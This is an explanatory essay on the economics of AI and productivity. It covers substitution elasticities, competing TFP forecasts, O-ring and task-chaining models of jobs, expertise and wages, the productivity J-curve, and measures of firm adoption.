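That proviso is the weaker part of the argument. Capital includes warehouses, lorries and looms as well as computers, and the measured elasticity is an average over all of them. In a review of models like this one, Restrepo (2025) and his co-authors explain that substitution between workers and machines depends on which tasks each does comparatively well. AI is good at tasks that earlier machines could not do, so past substitution may be a poor guide to substitution by AI.

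Consumers can also substitute one good for another, which is why Jones treated finished goods as substitutes in his model of rich and poor countries. If AI makes some goods and services very cheap, people will buy more of them and less of everything else. A single σ of 0.3 for the whole economy allows little of this substitution.

The second piece of evidence is the share of income that computers earn, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This fall fits σ below 1, but it is much smaller than σ = 0.3 alone would produce.

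Suppose computing became ten times cheaper after 2000, a cautious guess given how fast prices fell in the late 1990s. If computers had gained no new uses, σ = 0.3 would have cut their share from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. A fall to 3.0 percent implies σ of about 0.84, at which unlimited cognitive AI would make output more than eight times as high. But new uses could have kept computers' share up, in which case σ could be much lower.

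Direct estimates of substitution between tasks are rare. The best known comes from Humlum (2021), *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, which used Danish government records linking workers, firms and industrial robots. Firms that adopted robots produced more, laid off production workers and hired tech workers. Heckman's (2022) lecture slides on the paper show that the average firm's sales rose by 20 percent around the time it adopted robots, while its wage bill rose by 8 percent. Humlum used these data to fit a model of how firms reorganise production, and estimated how easily one production task replaces another.

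*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) reports an estimated elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.5. This estimate is relevant because it measures substitution between tasks directly. But it describes robots in factories, and may not show how well an economy could use unlimited legal advice to make up for a shortage of nurses.

Newer studies of AI mostly measure how easily it replaces a person at the same task. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms are replacing some spending on labour with AI at a 20- to 25-fold cost saving. Jones and Tonetti already assume that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Replacing people in one task doesn't necessarily relieve a shortage in another, so a firm that replaces all its copywriters with AI can still be short of lorry drivers.

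In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the degree of substitution between labour and AI depends on the scale of use. Training or fine-tuning a model costs the same whether a firm uses it once or a million times, so replacing people with AI pays at a large scale but may not at a small one. They apply the idea to computer vision.

Most of the evidence favours complements, but at least one cross-country regression puts the elasticity between tasks, σ, above 1, in which case the formula sets no ceiling on the gain. The gain from unlimited cognitive AI is very sensitive to σ in the range where the estimates disagree. Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent is a reasonable calculation from one defensible value of σ, not a measurement.

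### What the 2024 forecasts assumed

A ceiling on what perfect AI could add differs from a forecast of what actual AI will add. Acemoglu made the most cited forecast, in a paper first circulated in 2024. He forecast total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that more labour or more capital does not explain, over the following ten years.

Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the economy's gain from cheaper tasks is roughly their share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. If tasks worth 10 percent of GDP become 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 percent. This calculation doesn't require a value for σ, because firms have little reason to rearrange what they do when savings are small.

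Aghion and Bunel (2024) replied within months in *AI and Growth*, using the same formula. Their estimate was almost ten times as large, entirely because they used different inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
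| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

The last row is the product of the first four. Acemoglu's gain is 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24.

Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu's figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues' list of tasks that a language model could speed up. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require and found that about 60 percent of work in the United States is exposed. That share is not weighted by GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the weighted share would be similar, which holds if exposure is not concentrated in a few industries.

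Acemoglu's forecast looks weakest in the second row. The 23 percent is the share of exposed computer vision tasks where Svanberg and colleagues found that AI was worth the money for American firms at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that the cost of computing falls by 22 percent a year, which brings the share to about 50 percent within a decade. A fall of 50 percent a year would bring it to 80 percent.

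Both papers use rough estimates of time and money saved. Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one on office writing and one on customer service, while Aghion and Bunel added a third, on programming. The writing experiment found that people took 40 percent less time, while the customer service study found that agents resolved more queries per hour. A worker who takes 40 percent less time per task produces 67 percent more per hour, so averaging the two kinds of figure mixes different measures.

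Neither side's answer depends much on weak links. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI makes tasks that account for about 17 percent of all costs 40 percent cheaper. The exact CES calculation then gives a gain of 7.3 percent if tasks are perfect complements and 9.1 percent at σ = 1. The value of σ matters little until AI becomes so good that the remaining tasks dominate, and then it matters a great deal. Acemoglu is therefore cautious because he expects AI to do little, while Jones and Tonetti are cautious because they expect other tasks to be no more productive than before. An AI far better than Acemoglu expected would undermine his argument but not theirs.

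Aghion and Bunel also based an estimate on earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the spread of electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They reason that if AI has a similar effect, it should raise annual growth by between 0.8 and 1.3 points for a decade, after which the extra growth will end. Whether AI is as important as those technologies is disputed.

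Both forecasts concern the production of existing goods and services, and leave out any effect of AI on research. Aghion and Bunel say this could make their forecast too low. They say it could also be too high, because a handful of large firms already control much of the data and computing power and may keep new competitors out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects mainly to the omission of research. It argues that a paper claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy should not set aside the most important channels in a sentence, and that greater use of computing in research alone could double productivity growth.

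Most later estimates are higher than Acemoglu's, but they vary. *AI Economics* (2026) compares his forecast with one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic applied the same kind of framework to records of how people use Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. The data are much newer than the 2023 experiments, but they come from people who chose to use AI, and Anthropic sells the product. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, has an estimate closer to Acemoglu's. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) reports that the group expects a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055. Aghion and Bunel repeated their original numbers in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

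Anthropic's upper figure is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's ceiling. A gain of 1.8 points a year compounds to about 19.5 percent over ten years, slightly more than the formula's maximum for infinitely productive cognitive AI at σ = 0.3. Yet Anthropic's figure is for AI that people already use. If Anthropic is right, σ must be higher than 0.3 or workers and capital must adjust quickly. Alternatively, hours saved on separate tasks may overstate how much more finished work people produce.

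## Weak links inside jobs and workflows

An hour saved on one task adds to finished work only if the worker can use it elsewhere in the job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a series of steps in which a person has to check the AI's output. In both models, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do poorly predicts what will happen to the job.

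### More time for the remaining tasks

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb start from Kremer's O-ring function, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, and add a limit on time. Imas sets out the algebra. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks and produces a units of quality per hour, so spreading the time evenly gives each task a quality of ah/n. The firm can rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality θ. The worker then has the same hours for fewer tasks and does each of them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. If machines take over k tasks, output changes from (ah/n)^n to

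θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker has ten tasks and ten hours, and one hour's work on a task has a quality of 1. Output is the product of the ten qualities, so it starts at 1. Machines that are exactly as good as the worker then take over five of the tasks. The worker spends two hours on each of the other five, their quality rises to 2, and output rises to 2⁵, or 32. The whole gain comes from the worker's extra time, since the machines do their tasks no better than the worker did. Machines half as good as the worker would leave output at 1, because 0.5⁵ × 2⁵ = 1.

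The first of the paper's three results is that a firm can't judge each task separately. If output were the sum of the ten qualities instead of their product, every machine of quality 1 would add 1 to output, regardless of the other tasks. Because the qualities multiply, the gain from one machine depends on how many others the firm already has. The table shows this for machines of quality 1. The last column assumes each machine costs 5 units of output to rent.

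| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 2.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 12.1 | −2.9 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 21.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 32.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 39.1 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 3.33 | 37.0 | 2.0 |

The seventh machine lowers output, even before counting its cost, because by then the worker has two and a half hours for each remaining task and does it much better than the machine would.

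The second result is that firms adopt automation in bundles. A manager who tried one machine at a time would lose money on the first three and probably give up, while one who adopted six together would do very well. Adoption can also jump when machines improve gradually. At this rent, the firm's best choice is to adopt no machines if their quality is 0.95 and five if it is 0.96.

The third result is that pay can rise under partial automation. Before automation, an extra 1 percent of the worker's time improved ten tasks by 1 percent each and raised output by about 0.1 (10 percent of 1). With five tasks automated, it improves only five tasks but raises output by about 1.6 (5 percent of 32). The worker's time is worth about 16 times as much to the firm as before, and it would be worth more than before with any machine quality above about 0.57. How much of that gain reaches the worker depends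 on bargaining. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, a blog post about the paper, concludes that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The result doesn't establish that, because pay can rise while the owners of the machines gain even more.

These numbers are far too large to describe a real job. They come from assuming that quality rises in proportion to time, but a contract that a lawyer reads for ten hours is not ten times as good as one she reads for one hour. A milder version of the model assumes that the worker has a 10 percent error rate on every task, that doubling the time spent on a task halves the errors, and that the machines are perfect. Automating five tasks then raises output from 0.35 to 0.77, compared with 0.59 if the worker made no use of the freed time. The focus mechanism still matters, but there is little reason left to automate tasks in bundles, because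 each of the first five machines adds between 0.08 and 0.09. How lumpy adoption will be therefore depends on how much better people do their remaining tasks when they have more time for them, which the model has to assume.

### Why exposure scores can mislead

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement when the tasks are complements. People often read an exposure score of 50 percent as a forecast that half the job will disappear, which assumes that tasks are separable and each automated task removes its own share of the work. In the ten-task example, the firm can keep output at 1 and pay for five hours of work instead of ten, or it can keep the worker for the whole day and raise output to 32.

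Their conclusion holds only if customers will pay for better work. If customers want only what they had before, the firm will choose the five hours and the score will be exactly right.

The number of tasks in a job also matters, because firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, even if those jobs score low on exposure today. If automating a task costs a firm $10 million and 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves some of that person's time. If it is the last task, the firm saves the whole salary. Imas compares a management consultant, whose job combines at least seven or eight complementary tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. He says other people handle the loading and logistics, but this fits poorly with Karen Levy's account of the trade. If Levy is right, trucking has more tasks than Imas allows and is safer from automation.

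A reader of Imas's essay pointed out an implication for consultants. If firms wait to invest in automating a job's last tasks until only one or two remain, a job with many tasks could become steadily more valuable and then disappear very quickly.

### One check for several steps

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, machines need no supervision. But people still have to check most AI output, and checking can take as much time as the AI saves. Demirer and colleagues build their model around this checking time. They divide production into steps that have to happen in order. A worker can do a step by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give AI several steps in a row and check only the final output. A data scientist who asks AI for a report, for example, may have it find the data and run the analysis as part of the same request. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. Every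 step before the last is automated, because nobody checks its output separately.

Longer chains of steps reduce checking but are more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed. If a chain succeeds with probability p and the worker repeats it until it succeeds, it takes 1/p attempts on average. The expected time is therefore the time for one check divided by p, which is the product of the steps' success rates.

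Suppose a job has three steps, each of which takes ten minutes by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its output takes four minutes per attempt. AI succeeds 95 percent of the time on the first and last steps but only 30 percent of the time on the middle one. Considered alone, the middle step would take an average of 4/0.3, or 13.3 minutes with AI, so a person should do it by hand. But when the job is considered as a whole, the AI should do the middle step too.

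| Method | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| All three steps by hand | 30.0 |
| AI does each step, with a check after each | 21.8 |
| AI does the first and last steps, a person does the middle one | 18.4 |
| AI does all three steps, with one check at the end | 14.8 |

The single chain succeeds only 27 percent of the time, so it needs 3.7 attempts on average. It is still the better option because doing the middle step by hand takes ten minutes and requires the worker to check the first step separately. In this case, an exposure score would understate how much of the work AI takes over.

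Demirer and colleagues give an example with a much bigger gap, 15.6 against 35.4. Most of that saving comes from the first step, which nobody has to check when it is inside a chain. AI gets that step right 95 percent of the time, but checking it takes as long as doing it by hand.

Chaining would lose its advantage if the combined output took five minutes to check instead of four, because the chain would then take 18.5 minutes, longer than the mixed method. A longer check is quite likely, since a reader has more to verify in a report built on an AI's data and analysis than in one built on figures a person has already approved. Demirer and colleagues note that chaining still saves time if each added step lengthens the check by less than the step would take on its own.

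The model also assumes that the check catches every mistake. Suppose it misses one bad result in ten. In the three-step chain, 73 percent of attempts fail, so about 21 percent of the results the worker accepts would be wrong. With the mixed method, where AI does only the steps it is good at, about 1 percent of jobs would contain an AI error that the worker missed. The chain would also look faster, at 11.6 minutes, because the worker would stop sooner, so a firm that measured only speed would think it was doing well. These figures cover only the checks people make because AI errs. The law requires some other checks however accurate the AI is.

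Retries may be less useful than the formula implies, because AI that fails by misunderstanding something about a case will probably fail again on the second attempt. This matters less than one might expect, since a worker who tries the chain once and then falls back on the mixed method would take 17.4 minutes on average. Retries may also cost money. Demirer and colleagues assume that the firm pays a fixed subscription, so extra attempts are free. But Nicole Immorlica, one of the paper's co-authors, writes with Talgam-Cohen in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) that AI is expensive to use at scale, and that they have heard of a single student accidentally using up a whole course's budget.

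The order of the steps also matters, even between workflows with the same exposure score. In another example from the paper, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, no chain is worth forming, and the fastest method uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the job takes 24.2 minutes.

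Chaining also means improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then a large one. In the three-step job, a person does the middle step until AI's success rate on it reaches about 24 percent, so improvements below that level save no time. Above it, AI takes over the whole job, and every further improvement saves time. At 60 percent, the job takes 7.4 minutes. Demirer and colleagues compare this pattern to the productivity J-curve, in which the gains from a new technology arrive only after firms have reorganised around it.

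### Looking for chains in real work

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of their model. To do this, they needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people used it for, and the order of the steps.

Demirer and colleagues' first dataset is O*NET, the US government's catalogue of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, with the exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues gave each task. The usage data come from Anthropic, which matched millions of Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. O*NET does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, a language model, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

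The second dataset avoids that problem. The American Productivity & Quality Center, a membership organisation, publishes descriptions of business processes such as procurement and inventory, with the steps written down in order by practitioners. The dataset has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. It contains no information about AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task, but many steps had no good match. Only 4 percent of the steps were labelled as done with AI, compared with 13 percent of O*NET tasks.

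The first prediction is that steps done with AI appear next to each other. The average run of such steps was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both were longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same steps, but most runs must have been a single step. Some of the clustering in the business processes could come from how the steps were matched to O*NET tasks, because neighbouring steps with similar wording may have received their labels from the same task.

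The second prediction is that a task is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do. Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 O*NET tasks. People were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task immediately before, and the same was true for the task immediately after. Comparing only tasks in related occupations, or tasks of the same type, reduced the difference to between 4 and 6 points, which is still large given that people use AI for 13 percent of tasks overall. After these adjustments, using AI for tasks two places away made almost no difference. The researchers could not repeat the test on the business processes, which had too few similar steps.

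The third prediction, that a workflow will use less AI if its exposed steps are scattered, held in the data on business processes. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those with one standard deviation more scatter had a share of steps done with AI that was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the test works only where people have recorded the true order of the steps. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for this prediction comes from the dataset with the weaker information about AI.

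Demirer and colleagues checked the task order that the language model produced in several ways. Ten different prompts led to the same conclusions, and the method recovered much of the true order when they tested it on the business processes and on eight logs of real work, such as loan applications. The larger gap is that none of the data shows anyone checking AI output. Anthropic's records show that people used Claude for neighbouring tasks, but not whether they checked each result or only the last. People may use AI for neighbouring tasks because the tasks are alike or because the same tool is already open. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

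### Which tasks disappear

The number and order of the tasks that AI takes over don't show how difficult those tasks are. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two groups of American clerks whose work looked equally easy to computerise 40 years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 percent and their employment has fallen by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent and their employment has risen by 175 percent.

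The difference lies in which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left clerks with the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left workers with mainly counting and stocking. More people could do that job, and competition among them held wages down.

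This pattern can reverse within one occupation. Amazon's inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades, which may leave fewer jobs that are more technical and better paid.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 and matched them to wages and employment in 1980 and 2018. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports that 64.5 percent of the tasks that disappeared were routine, while 75.6 percent of the new ones were abstract. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall. When required expertise fell, wages fell and employment tended to rise.

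Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how rare the words in a task's description are, on the theory that experts need their own vocabulary. Their lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026), list some of the scores. Making beds scores −10.9, as one would expect, but singing with or without accompaniment scores 11.3, while monitoring aircraft as they arrive, refuel and depart scores only 4.2. The measure seems reasonable on average but unreliable for a particular job. Among managers, higher measured expertise went with lower pay, although that estimate is imprecise.

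The theory also assumes that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep its workers busy. Employment then changes mainly because more or fewer people qualify for the job. This assumption rules out the possibility that an occupation shrinks because customers don't want more of its output, which can happen in practice.

### When firms redraw the job

A firm can also change which tasks belong to which job. In the long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, a worker's wage for every hour reflects all the skills the job needs. For example, a university pays a professor's rate even for the minutes a professor spends wiping the board. It could hire someone at a lower wage to do that, but finding that person and explaining the task would delay the lecture. Firms keep jobs broad to avoid such hand-offs.

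AI can shift this trade-off in either direction. A worker who only checks AI output may need less skill, which makes it cheaper to combine several tasks in one job. But AI can also make hand-offs easier, for instance by summarising what the previous worker did, which makes it cheaper to split jobs up. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that redrawing jobs can protect a senior role while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task.

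Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* calls a job a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply separate the automated tasks from the rest, and a strong bundle if it can't. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and employment in American travel agencies is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed plan complicated and expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, much as Autor and Thompson would expect when a job loses its simpler tasks.

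Customer service is harder to split, because a routine call can become difficult halfway through. A leading Chinese customer service firm has used a specialised AI model for two years and still relies on people to notice what customers leave unsaid. Passing each conversation back and forth between AI and staff would solve the problem in principle, but one of the firm's senior managers said "the coordination cost would be too high." Better AI could weaken this kind of bundle, since a system that could also handle the difficult part of a call would not need to pass it on.

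### The last 10 percent

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that 10 percent becomes a better job and when it means fewer workers. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy and give clients better advice, or the firm might have the same number of clients and need fewer lawyers.

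The effect on employment depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1, a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1 percent. Suppose labour is a firm's only cost, each worker becomes ten times as productive, and the price falls by 90 percent. At an elasticity of 1, customers buy ten times as much and employment stays the same. At 0.5, they buy 3.2 times as much and employment falls by 68 percent. At 1.5, they buy 32 times as much and employment more than triples. Imas therefore puts the dividing line between hiring and layoffs at an elasticity of 1.

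For most firms the threshold is higher, because wages are only part of their costs. If wages are half of total costs and AI does 90 percent of the work for free, the price can fall by only 45 percent. Each unit still needs a tenth of the labour it did before, so sales have to rise tenfold to keep employment steady. That would take a price elasticity of demand of about 3.9, which few products are likely to have. Smaller savings raise the same problem, though better quality can offset some of it by attracting customers who would not have come for a lower price alone.

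Demand for scans had plenty of room to grow when hospitals replaced film, but demand for tax preparation has less because most clients need only one return a year.

The expertise that the remaining work requires then affects who does it and what it pays. If the remaining 10 percent is the hardest part, as with accounting clerks, people who can do it will earn more, and some of their colleagues will have to leave even if demand doesn't fall. If AI automates the hardest part instead, more people can do the job, and it will pay less.

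Payroll data may miss some of these changes. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI to finish the documentation sooner and spends the extra time improving a tool she enjoys working on. Her pay and hours look the same, although she is doing different work. He suggests that researchers record how people spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, as well as the quality of the tasks that remain, neither of which exposure scores include.

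A worker who does the last 10 percent is also highly valuable only while no machine can do it. In the gentler version of the ten-task job, with nine perfect machines, a worker who spends all day on the tenth task does it at a quality of 0.99. Output would be zero without the worker, so the firm would pay up to the full value of the output to keep them. If a machine can do the tenth task at a quality of 0.95, the worker adds only 0.04 to output, even though the machine is worse.

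## Fitting AI into organisations

A firm that replaces the last person on a job also loses what that person knew about how the firm works. Suppose a wholesaler wants AI to handle refund requests from start to finish. A general chatbot can already read a complaint and write a polite reply, but to pay the refund it needs access to the order records and the payment system, which may list the same customer under two names. It also has to know unwritten rules, such as never asking the biggest customer for a receipt. Someone has to customise the model for refunds and test it on old cases. Managers have to redesign the process, decide who takes the requests that the AI can't settle, and train the staff. Better AI can help with much of this integration work, but people still have to grant the access, explain the unwritten rules and agree on the new process.

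Integration is only part of the reason managers give for not adopting AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 US Census Bureau survey that asked factory managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Cost was named by 43 percent, while 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, 12 percent lacked expertise, 9 percent mentioned employees' attitudes and about 1 percent worried about regulations or standards. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 corporate finance chiefs from around the end of 2025. Common reasons for not investing were that the technology was too immature (42 percent) and that staff did not know how to use it (36 percent). Immaturity is a complaint about the AI itself, so it may matter less now that models are better.

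### When customising a model pays

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives an example of customisation costing more than it saves. A small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and checking food quality makes up about 6 percent of their work. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. The bakery would realise even that saving only if it could shorten shifts or bake more bread, because the time saved is less than a third of one job.

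An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. Each baker's checking costs $2,880 a year, so a system costing $200,000 a year would pay for itself in a firm with about 70 bakers. The researchers call this break-even point the minimum viable scale.

They applied the same reasoning to 414 tasks that computer vision could do. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and a firm with more than a million could not justify automating the last 15 percent. If one supplier sold a system to a whole industry at competitive prices, AI would be cheaper than labour for up to 88 percent of vision work, measured by the wages paid for it, compared with 23 percent (the figure in Acemoglu's forecast) if each firm paid for its own system. The small bakery may therefore need better AI less than it needs a company that sells flour inspection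 to every bakery.

Cheaper computing does less to reduce the cost of a project if people do the customising. Suppose a project costs $100,000, with $80,000 for computing and $20,000 for staff to collect data and connect old software. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $28,000. Another tenfold drop in the price of computing reduces the total only to $20,800.

The Brookings figures describe systems built for one visual task each, so the argument is weaker for general models. A baker can now photograph a sack of flour and ask a chatbot about it for the price of a subscription, which leaves almost no fixed cost to recover. But the bakery saves no time if photographing the flour takes as long as looking at it.

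Baslandze and colleagues found that small firms spend most of their AI budgets on subscriptions and other running costs, while large firms also pay for hardware and for tailoring AI tools to their needs. Half of the surveyed firms expected to spend no more than $35,000 on AI in 2026, although the median firm had 118 employees. That budget covers tools but leaves little for redesigning the work.

### The productivity J-curve

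A firm that has its staff redesign their work is making an investment, but its accounts mostly record the cost and not the asset. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them clean up data, rewrite procedures and retrain colleagues, so the firm makes only 90 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although those ten workers are producing something valuable. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity is now 20 percent higher than at the start, but this overstates the gain because it leaves out the 20 worker-years spent on the new process. Plotted over time, measured productivity forms a J shape, falling before it rises.

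The theory is hard to test early on because it predicts disappointing productivity figures at first, and so does the simpler theory that AI doesn't help much. Only the later upturn in productivity would distinguish the two.

The slow electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, is the usual historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft that drove the machines through belts. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shaft, which changed little about the work. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. Rearranging the machines often required a different building, so an owner with a sound factory and a working steam engine had good reason to wait. In 1990,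 the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

Productivity growth did eventually pick up with computers. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that American output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before the surge faded. But electricity and computers are only two cases, which is little evidence for a general pattern.

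### AI in American factories

McElheran and colleagues looked for a J-curve inside individual firms. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories in 2021, which had a 68 percent response rate. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the AI was mainly machine vision, forecasting and similar systems. In a follow-up paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), McElheran, Yang and colleagues report that 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI.

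Plants that used more AI were less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use (a typical difference between plants) was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for size, industry, equipment, other software, management and education. In a separate dataset that followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017, the loss was around 2 percent.

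The researchers' best-known estimate, a productivity loss of about 44 percent, is much larger. To get closer to cause and effect, they compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. The second group used about 8 percent more AI, and the researchers attributed the difference in productivity to that extra use. The estimate applies to plants that adopted AI only because they had the expertise, roughly 3 percent of the sample.

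There are reasons to doubt a figure as large as 44 percent. Only 12 percent of managers named expertise, so the comparison group probably includes many who had never seriously considered AI. The estimate does pass one useful check. In single-plant firms and in workshops that make goods to order, expertise made no clear difference to AI use. It made none to productivity either, as one would expect if expertise matters only through AI. All three methods find a loss, but 1 to 2 percent is a better guide to the typical plant than 44 percent.

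The losses came partly from accounts that miss the investment and partly from real disruption. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants at least 25 years old accounted for much of the damage. Many of them had dropped practices that used to work, such as reviewing performance figures with front-line workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' loss. Those routines had passed workers' knowledge up to managers, so the plants may have lost the undocumented knowledge that integration depends on.

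The upturn also appeared among firms that used AI in 2017 and still existed in 2021, which grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent over four years in which employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5 percent. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker. These results cover only surviving firms, so they overstate AI's benefits if adopting it helped put some firms out of business. The study does not establish how long the gains take to exceed the losses.

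British evidence suggests that good management makes AI adoption more likely. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, scored firms on how they set targets, tracked performance, solved problems and handled staff in 2020, then checked which used AI in 2023. Better-managed firms were more likely to adopt it than other firms of the same size, age, industry and region. The link was stronger for AI than for cloud computing, robots or specialised software. Because the scores came first, AI cannot have produced the good management, although something else, such as ambitious owners, could explain both. In 2023, only 8.6 percent of firms had built AI into their work, compared with 75.1 percent for cloud computing, and half said that AI did not apply to their business.

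The pattern is more mixed in American factories, where plants that monitored production closely used more AI but plants that tied pay and promotion to performance used less.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The question originally covered only the use of AI to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent.

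A chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows adoption in the newer series rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, adoption averaged 40.7 percent over recent surveys, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). He also notes that the survey's wording has changed again. Since October 19, following an executive order, it has asked about the use of "Super Intelligence", so the next figures may not be comparable.

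Other counts are much higher. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 78 percent of American firms use AI. Among businesses in the records of one company, Ramp, more than half paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) wrongly applies that result to all businesses, though the data cover only those in Ramp's records, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Surveys of workers put the figure at about 41 percent, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by number of employees, which raises the Bureau's 18 percent to 32.

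| Who | What counts as use | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | The same | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
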